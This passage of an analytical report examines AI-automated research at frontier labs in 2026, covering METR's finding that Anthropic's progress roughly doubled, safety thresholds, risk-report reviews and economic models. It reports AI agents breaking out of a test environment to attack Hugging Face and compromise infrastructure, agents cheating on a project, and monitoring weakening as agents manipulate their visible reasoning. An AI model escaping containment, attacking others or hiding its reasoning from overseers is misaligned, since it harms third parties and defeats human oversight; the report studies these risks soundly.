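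METR also looked for obstacles that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year, and found no obvious ones. This is a weaker claim than a forecast of acceleration, because bottlenecks are often hard to see until a company reaches them, as Anthropic found when code review became one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public can't judge how thoroughly METR looked.

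### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and used it to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate which findings depended on redacted evidence. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

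Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Commercial secrecy is a believable reason, since a description of what made training more efficient would be valuable to a competitor. But Anthropic also has an interest in how fast people think it is moving. It isn't obvious whether it benefits more from seeming fast or slow, because a faster pace impresses investors but also alarms regulators.

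Outsiders can refit the AECI chart, as dprkay did, but the redactions leave them little evidence for judging AI's share of the acceleration or the absence of bottlenecks, which matter more for 2027. Full access might not settle these questions, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were probably not looking to confirm what they already believed.

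### The alarmed readings

Cotra calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra's larger worry is that the effect compounds. If better models speed up research, the next models arrive sooner and speed it up again.

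Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has raised the pace of research to 1.7 times its historical rate. Splitting a doubling into two factors gives about the same number, with AI's 80% share contributing a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else a factor of 1.15. This pace would put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario several of the group helped to write, in which AI automates AI research. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of a pace that fast by November.

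They concluded that their model had been wrong and brought their forecasts forward. That is reasonable up to a point, but an estimate this surprising is more likely than usual to be too high. At the bottom of METR's range, where the overall acceleration is 1.3, the same calculation attributes a factor of only about 1.2 to AI. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, responded to the report by calling for a pause and thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

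Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that alarmed readers tend to conflate. He treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, because the agents are better and improving faster than he had thought. He sees weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubling without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest theories of bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Davidson adds that if AI didn't cause the acceleration, ordinary research must have become more productive than anyone expected, which would make future automated research more powerful too.

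### Does the index measure the right thing?

A more basic doubt is whether higher scores mean better research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how agents perform in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the ECI-based estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If an agent's ECI score implied a time horizon of 40 hours, for example, the horizon based on OpenAI's data would be little more than an hour.

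A constant gap would leave METR's result intact, since a measure that always overstates ability 33-fold still gives the right growth rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-world time horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. Four months of data from another company aren't enough to establish that the same is happening at Anthropic, and changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of the difference. Still, one would expect this pattern if models are improving mainly at tasks that benchmarks can score. Anthropic's models could then be improving twice as fast on the AECI, with a much smaller speed-up at choosing experiments or recognising a failed project.

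## Safety thresholds, incidents and pauses

METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a doubling as a warning line. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they would want stronger safeguards. All three policies cover automated AI research because faster AI progress would bring other dangers sooner.

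Companies' statements about these thresholds are useful evidence of how mature their agents are. Declaring a threshold crossed brings a developer scrutiny and extra work, so developers are more likely to understate their agents' abilities in these statements than in product launches.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is that its models could "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This requires that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

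Anthropic uses "double the rate" to mean two years' progress in one. In its example, training compute triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. A year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

The pace must also be double that of Anthropic's fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. METR's baseline was instead the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch. For example, if Anthropic's capabilities index had risen by 15 points a year on average in that period and 18 a year in its fastest stretch, a current rise of 29 a year would be roughly double the average but only 1.6 times the fastest pace, so it would miss the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold,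 while the company said in its November stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. The public figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

In July 2026 Anthropic said it would not count steady or slowing progress as dramatic acceleration, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Agents could therefore take over most of the research without a dramatic acceleration, for example if easy ideas ran out and the agents' work only maintained the old pace. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue instead of speeding up.

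Anthropic has changed the threshold several times. In 2025 it had a separate, lower level for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, but the current policy has no such level. Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change makes sense, but a threshold that a company keeps redefining as its models approach it is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance.

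### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds compare

The table sets Anthropic's threshold beside those in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for full automation | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | "May imminently meet" the threshold for faster research (November 2026) |
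| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | The September announcement of the research intern gives no rating |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Neither reached by Gemini 4 Argon |

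The companies set very different standards. A company could meet Anthropic's threshold by doubling its pace and still be far from OpenAI's "critical" level, which requires roughly a fivefold speed-up. It is harder to say whether an intern-level agent would meet OpenAI's "high" level, which is set by the help a mid-career engineer would give. An agent that does only well-defined tasks is less capable than that engineer, but a researcher who runs several such agents all day might get as much help from them.

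Google's result comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, as reported by the forecasting service FutureSearch. It is consistent with what Google has published about AlphaEvolve, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. But Google's threshold doesn't define "substantially" with a number, so Google has more discretion than Anthropic in deciding when it has reached its threshold.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

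Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its own models. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

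METR objected most to Anthropic's use of a staff survey. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR took them into account in an updated review but kept its verdict.

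METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR's agreement is better evidence of how mature agents are than its criticism, because METR found the model well short of automating research even though it distrusted Anthropic's argument.

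In its August report, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's best task-based tests had become too easy to show how much better the newest models were.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

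In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

However, the public learned of the possible crossing 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was working at double its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it once did in about 32 weeks. Outside reviews will need to speed up as research does, or they will mostly describe models the company has already replaced.

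METR staff also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the risk of models pursuing unintended goals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The review was lightweight and based only on the confidential report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. If the reviewers are right, the low rating depends partly on the agents' limited abilities and could stop being justified as the agents improve.

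### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents caused serious damage despite their limits. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated workspaces for training. It restored the service with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

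OpenAI presented the pause as a response to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Kahn, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face autonomously. In September OpenAI also confirmed an incident it had not disclosed, in which other agents had spent two months posting on a German wiki.

OpenAI paused only part of its research. Some training resumed under stronger controls, while other work stayed paused. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models in the class of GPT-6 Astra went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

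Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains why training doesn't reliably prevent such behaviour. Developers can reward a model for following written principles while it works towards a goal, which works well on average but is unreliable in situations the training didn't cover. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned. Developers can also give a model good values through the text it learns from, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend those values to achieve the goals. Research agents are especially exposed to this second problem because developers want them to keep working on difficult goals for days.

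The incident shows a kind of unreliability that success rates do not measure. Agents that compromise shared infrastructure may force hundreds of people to stop their experiments, whereas an agent that fails to fix a piece of code wastes some of one researcher's time.

Very rare failures also become likely when agents do enough work. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and its agents complete 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher each day, the average reported for OpenAI in October. Over 250 working days, that comes to about 1.4 million agent-workdays. At a rate of one serious breach per million agent-workdays, the company would average more than one a year. Ordinary tests are far too small to detect such a rate. Copies of the same model also share the same weaknesses, so several may fail at once.

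A company can prepare for this by limiting what agents can reach and monitoring what they do. OpenAI already uses an additional 20% of computing power for safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Its main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI avoids training this text directly, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions when writing it.

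Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". Agents increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. Pachocki believes these problems can be overcome and reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But even if agents behave better on average, a company can't safely leave thousands of them unattended if it is losing the ability to notice when some misbehave.

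### Where the computing power went

On 7 August, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models initially used about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed. For every 1,000 GPUs at the start, the number used by Astra-class models would have fallen from about 255 to 104 and the number used by other models would have risen from about 745 to 873, reducing the total by only about 2%.

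The Next Web takes this as evidence against relying on voluntary slowdowns, since the computing power moved to other work even though the company wanted its restriction to succeed. But OpenAI had aimed the restriction at one class of models, and work on those models fell by more than half. The July shutdown of a service that many projects shared sharply reduced total computing for reinforcement learning. A safety limit can therefore slow research as a whole, but only if it also covers the other work that could use the computing power.

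The August figures cover one week and only reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much the restriction delayed Astra or what OpenAI achieved with the extra GPUs for its other models. Some of the extra experiments probably produced methods that OpenAI could later apply to Astra, because researchers often test ideas on weaker models first. So limiting the strongest model may delay the use of new methods more than their discovery.

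OpenAI argues that debates about pace should also consider what to do with the computing power freed by safety limits. One option is to reserve it for safety research. Without such a rule, a limit on one model may do little to slow the company as a whole.

### The calls for a slower pace

Pachocki thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. He wants those standards to become mandatory, enforced by independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies. In July he had signed an open letter asking the American government to pace AI development.

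Anthropic's leaders have made similar appeals. In June the company argued that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. His first concern, according to Brinsa, was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

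Sceptics can point to the companies' actions. OpenAI published Pachocki's essay three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from customers protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but it needn't slow AI research, because the company's own researchers can still use the model.

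Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It says that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of the company's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026.

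Anthropic's current policy commits it to delaying development in two situations once it has, or is about to have, a model above the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must delay until it matches their safety standards. Neither condition applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the policy is least binding in the kind of close race that the company worries about.

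Each company can also use the same argument to justify continuing. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is working towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't think that greatly accelerating research is the right choice for the field. If Anthropic reasons the same way, both may keep going even though they would prefer a slower race. The argument therefore supports binding rules more than it supports trusting either company to stop. Such rules would have to let outsiders verify what agents are doing inside the companies, which is much harder than checking which models they sell.

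### Using automated researchers to make AI safer

The companies also argue that slowing down too much would delay safety research. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment. Pachocki supports this by citing past cases in which safety and capabilities work advanced together. He says that training on human feedback made models both better behaved and more useful, and that monitoring models' chains of thought became possible only because of reasoning models. He also doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, people will soon find a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned to new situations.

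Anthropic's weak-to-strong project gives this argument some support, although the agents cheated and the transfer to a production model failed. But many alignment questions lack a reliable score like the one the agents had in that project.

Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. It is particularly hard to measure whether a model will stay honest in an unfamiliar situation when it believes nobody is watching. The same agents may therefore speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, leaving safety further behind even as it progresses faster.

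Anthropic's policy warns that, once AI systems can automate research, they may do much of the work behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. A company would then have to know that its agents were trustworthy before relying on their finding that other models are safe to trust.

This problem is smaller when agents look for faults. If an agent finds a way around a safeguard, a person can reproduce it, whatever the agent's motives. Anthropic plans to have AI search logs of all its important development work for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. An agent's report that it found nothing is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have missed something or hidden it. Automated researchers could therefore become very useful for exposing unsafe systems well before anyone can rely on them to show that a system is safe.

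## How automated work does and does not speed up AI progress

Anthropic's safety threshold depends on whether automation has helped to double the pace of progress. Campbell reported that Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's main analysis, which found Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Economists' models linking automated work to the pace of progress give very different results depending on what limits research.

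### The work that remains

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and AI takes over a share s of that work at no cost in time. The researcher still has to do the rest, so the project can go at most this many times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Automating 26% of a 100-hour project leaves 74 hours of work, so the project speeds up by a factor of at most about 1.35. Automating 80% leaves 20 hours and raises that limit to 5. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also applies to organisations. The last steps towards full automation raise the limit most. Automating the first 10% raises it only from 1 to 1.11, but going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10.

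The formula assumes that the automated work takes no time, that handing it over creates no new work, and that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. If AI instead does its share, s, k times as fast, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

Anthropic's two best-known percentages both differ from s, the share of research work that is automated. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, but if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, automating 80% of it removes only 40% of the work, for a speed-up of 1.67. Anthropic's index of the share of work that Claude leads, which stands at 26%, is closer to s because it weights tasks by human time. But a person still has to supervise those tasks. If supervision takes a fifth of the time the tasks once took, the speed-up falls from 1.35 to 1.26. The index also leaves out Claude's help with tasks that people lead. If Claude halved the time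 needed for half of those, the overall speed-up would be 1.65, including the time spent on supervision.

The assumption of a fixed mix of tasks is also too strict, because researchers can do more of the tasks that have become cheap. Someone who gets code for almost nothing can test five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for some of this substitution. With moderate substitution, the limit in such a model becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s)², which is 1.8 when s is 26% and 25 when s is 80%. Making AI cheaper brings research closer to this limit by letting a company do more of the tasks AI can already do, but raising the limit requires AI that can take over tasks that now need people.

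### Researchers and chips

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs, automating 80% of the human work makes it only 1.67 times as fast. A common way to model the two inputs is

progress = labour^0.4 × compute^0.6

With an illustrative exponent of 0.4 for labour, ten times as much labour and the same number of chips would give 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the progress. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of both labour and chips, the extra labour would achieve nothing.

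In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 when neither can replace the other and 1 in the formula above. The table shows how much faster progress would be if labour increased while compute and the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 stayed the same.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
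| 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 21 |

The choice of model matters a great deal once a company can run the equivalent of a hundred researchers for each one it employs. It hardly matters while agents only double what researchers get done, except in the extreme case of σ = 0, so today's gains are weak evidence of what fully automated research would achieve.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If compute can replace researchers, the companies should have bought far more of it per employee, and they did. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily.

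But frontier models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 yearly observations therefore support both extremes, depending on how compute is measured.

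The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, rather than a third as much, though the two sources may define research differently.

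How badly a shortage of chips would slow automated research depends largely on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. Wen and Hall's optimisers give reason to doubt that small experiments do, because the optimisers' advantage shrank as models grew. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, suggest that researchers could get round the shortage by extrapolating better from small experiments, using less compute per experiment, or choosing approaches that need less compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, using less compute per experiment doesn't help. A method that halves the compute a test needs also lets the company train a frontier model that is effectively twice as large, so the number of near-frontier tests it can run stays the same. Better extrapolation does help, but it requires research judgement, which agents don't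 yet have enough of.

Other published figures give rough values for the exponents. If companies spend efficiently, an input's exponent equals its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share as the exponent, ten times the labour would produce 2.2 times the progress. Kwa, the METR researcher who estimated uplift from Anthropic's code, cites exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, so the same increase in labour would produce 3.5 times the progress.

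### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's estimate is a useful test of these models because it starts from the eightfold rise in code per person that Anthropic measured. If coding and other work each have an exponent of one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half of people's time, even instant coding would at most have doubled the output of both. The amount of code rose eightfold, so either code partly replaces other work or a lot of it contributes very little.

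Kwa favours the first explanation and shows that the estimate hardly depends on how easily code replaces other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers should have moved their time away from coding, so they would need very fast agents to produce eight times as much code. With a 23-fold speed-up, for example, they would now spend only 17% of their time coding. If code replaces other work easily, they should spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would explain the eightfold output. The differences in speed-up and coding time almost cancel out, so the uplift stays within 3% of 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions.

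The estimate depends much more on how valuable the code is. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range, 1.8, reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it has very little value, which would lower the uplift to 1.6.

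Kwa replies that longer code can't explain the recent trend. Output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. Longer code could account for that rise only if newer models were far wordier than their predecessors. This is a good answer on code length, but it doesn't rule out that people kept finding more low-value things to build. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, which excludes any help with tasks other than coding.

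Figures from OpenAI suggest that more code doesn't necessarily lead to more experiments. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum posts, points out that code per contributor at OpenAI has also risen steeply, to about eight times its earlier level on a naive reading, while experiments per researcher have almost levelled out. A limited supply of chips could explain this, though the experiments may also have become larger or better chosen.

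If the earlier calculation for Anthropic uses the exponents Kwa cites instead of equal ones, an uplift of 2.8 makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. So even an estimate that takes Anthropic's code at face value explains less than half of the acceleration METR found.

### When each improvement makes the next one easier

Agents that speed up AI research can also help produce better agents. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Good's conclusion doesn't follow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

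Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as an elasticity. Suppose the methods for training AI become 1% more efficient, while the number of people and chips stays the same. Let E be the percentage by which the next year's improvement, measured in absolute terms, then increases. It combines two opposing effects, because better methods produce more capable agents but also use up the easy ideas. Each time the efficiency of methods doubles, its percentage growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(E − 1):

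| E | Growth rate after one doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 87% of the earlier rate | Progress slows down |
| 1 | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 115% of the earlier rate | Acceleration that sustains itself |

In industries from farming to semiconductors, E has been well below 1, and companies have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. AI developers add people and chips every year, so their progress can be fast, and even speed up, while E is below 1. METR's result alone is therefore not evidence that the loop sustains itself.

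Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms a company could measure. They assume that methods and research inputs have both tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in inputs produces about the same percentage improvement in methods. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes roughly a 15% improvement in methods. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each one-point gain makes research at least 15% more productive.

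They put the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents had little measurable benefit. The 9% figure assumes that researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated in March. Researchers would have had to become about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold. Anthropic's informal Slack polls in October gave a figure of about 12, but by then the company's best internal model was presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

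The 9% is also an average over more than a year. The latest points may have been worth much more than the first, because agents have only recently become good enough to take over whole tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

The 9% threshold that Chan and colleagues calculate is also uncertain. One estimate they list puts the yearly improvement in methods at tenfold across all stages of training. With research inputs still tripling, research would be about twice as rewarding and the threshold would fall to 7%. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold for pretraining at frontier scale, would raise it to 18%. More fundamentally, they note that all such estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some methods, including the Transformer, work much better in large models, so part of the apparent reward for good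 ideas may come from having more chips.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's compute, and agents can improve only one of them. However efficient that one becomes, the whole run gets at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". The same limit applied on a small scale when AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in Gemini's training but barely shortened the training itself.

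The time each round of AI improvement takes also limits progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can't become infinite in finite time unless the length of each round rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that. A company that needs four months to train, test and adopt each new model gets three rounds a year, however capable its agents are.

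### Naam's case and Anthropic's

The most thorough sceptical argument is Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that ideas get harder to find. Better AI may therefore be needed to prevent a slowdown.

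Naam's chart of the loop refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures put the loop only about 1.7 times below the threshold. Their model can produce his range if agents have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, rather than four times. This assumption is plausible, since OpenAI's staff survey implies a gain of 1.3 to 1.7 times. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether one believes Anthropic's staff or OpenAI's.

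Naam's claim that there is no sign of a runaway acceleration is the weakest part of his case. He made it before METR published its assessment, and an early stage of self-sustaining acceleration would look much like a doubling of the pace. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

Anthropic's best counterargument is that most progress is incremental, so agents can take over most of the work even without good research judgement. Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and agents do everything else instantly, the bottleneck formula gives a 20-fold speed-up.

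Anthropic itself writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on "tools and resources", which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. This weakens the argument, because agents improve the tools but don't supply the chips. If progress depends on the number of experiments, automating the work around them will soon leave compute as the main limit. Revenue from better AI systems can help indirectly by paying for more chips, an effect Cunningham and colleagues include in a wider version of their model. But this loop is slower, because building data centres takes much longer than writing code.

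On present evidence, a large but limited speed-up seems more likely than either the weak feedback loop Naam describes or one that already sustains itself. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### Measurements that would settle more of it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The metrics cover human oversight as well as speed, and Chan and colleagues stress that no single one is enough. Staff numbers and the division of computing power are among the easiest for companies to report. Tracking how researchers spend their time takes more work, and trials that compare people with AI take even more. Governments could collect commercially sensitive information confidentially and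 publish industry totals.

Several of the metrics would help to separate Naam's view from Anthropic's, especially together with the data that Cunningham and colleagues request.

| Measurement | Result that would favour Naam | Result that would favour Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | More hours spent checking agents' work and waiting for chips | Routine work disappears, and each person directs many more useful projects |
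| Division of computing power | Experiments queue for chips while agents sit idle | More useful results from the same compute for experiments |
| Staff surveys and trials of newer models | Each capability point makes research far less than 15% more productive | The gain per point rises past 15% |
| Efficiency of methods compared with research inputs | The same improvement costs more each year | Methods improve faster than inputs grow |

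Another proposed metric is the share of spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. It is harder to interpret because a rising share could mean either that compute is replacing researchers or that each experiment has become more expensive. The same ambiguity gave Whitfill and Wu two opposite answers. To interpret the share, readers would also need to know how many experiments of each size a company runs. OpenAI has begun to publish some of this information, and its November report has sections on how researchers allocate their time and on the cost of agents relative to staff.

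Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheap survey. A company would ask its research managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. With the illustrative exponents of 0.4 for researchers and 0.6 for compute, the answers should be about 1.3, 1.5 and 2. If neither input can replace the other, they should be 1, 1 and 2. Managers might guess badly, but the two patterns differ enough that even rough answers would be informative.

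A randomised trial, which Cunningham and colleagues also want, could measure the gain from better models more directly. A developer could give randomly chosen teams a new model a month before the others. With a model that scores five points higher, those teams should get about twice as much done as the others if the loop sustains itself, and about one and a half times as much if each point still adds 9% to output. Teams would probably accept this more readily than giving up agents altogether.

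## Forecasts for 2027

Forecasts for the end of 2027 range from agents that finish tasks of a few weeks to AI that outperforms the best human research teams. The forecasters disagree about how much today's agents speed up research and how soon a chip shortage will limit them. They are also predicting different events, so they disagree less than the range suggests.

### What the forecasters are predicting

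The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, uses three milestones:

- *Automated Coder*: a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

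A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't necessarily dismiss its staff. The definition compares AI alone with people alone, so a company that would pick AI if it had to choose could still get better research by using both.

In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Clark predicted that AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement (a closed loop) would more likely than not exist by the end of 2028. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought somebody might demonstrate it with a model below the frontier within a year or two. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is less demanding, since people would still supervise it.

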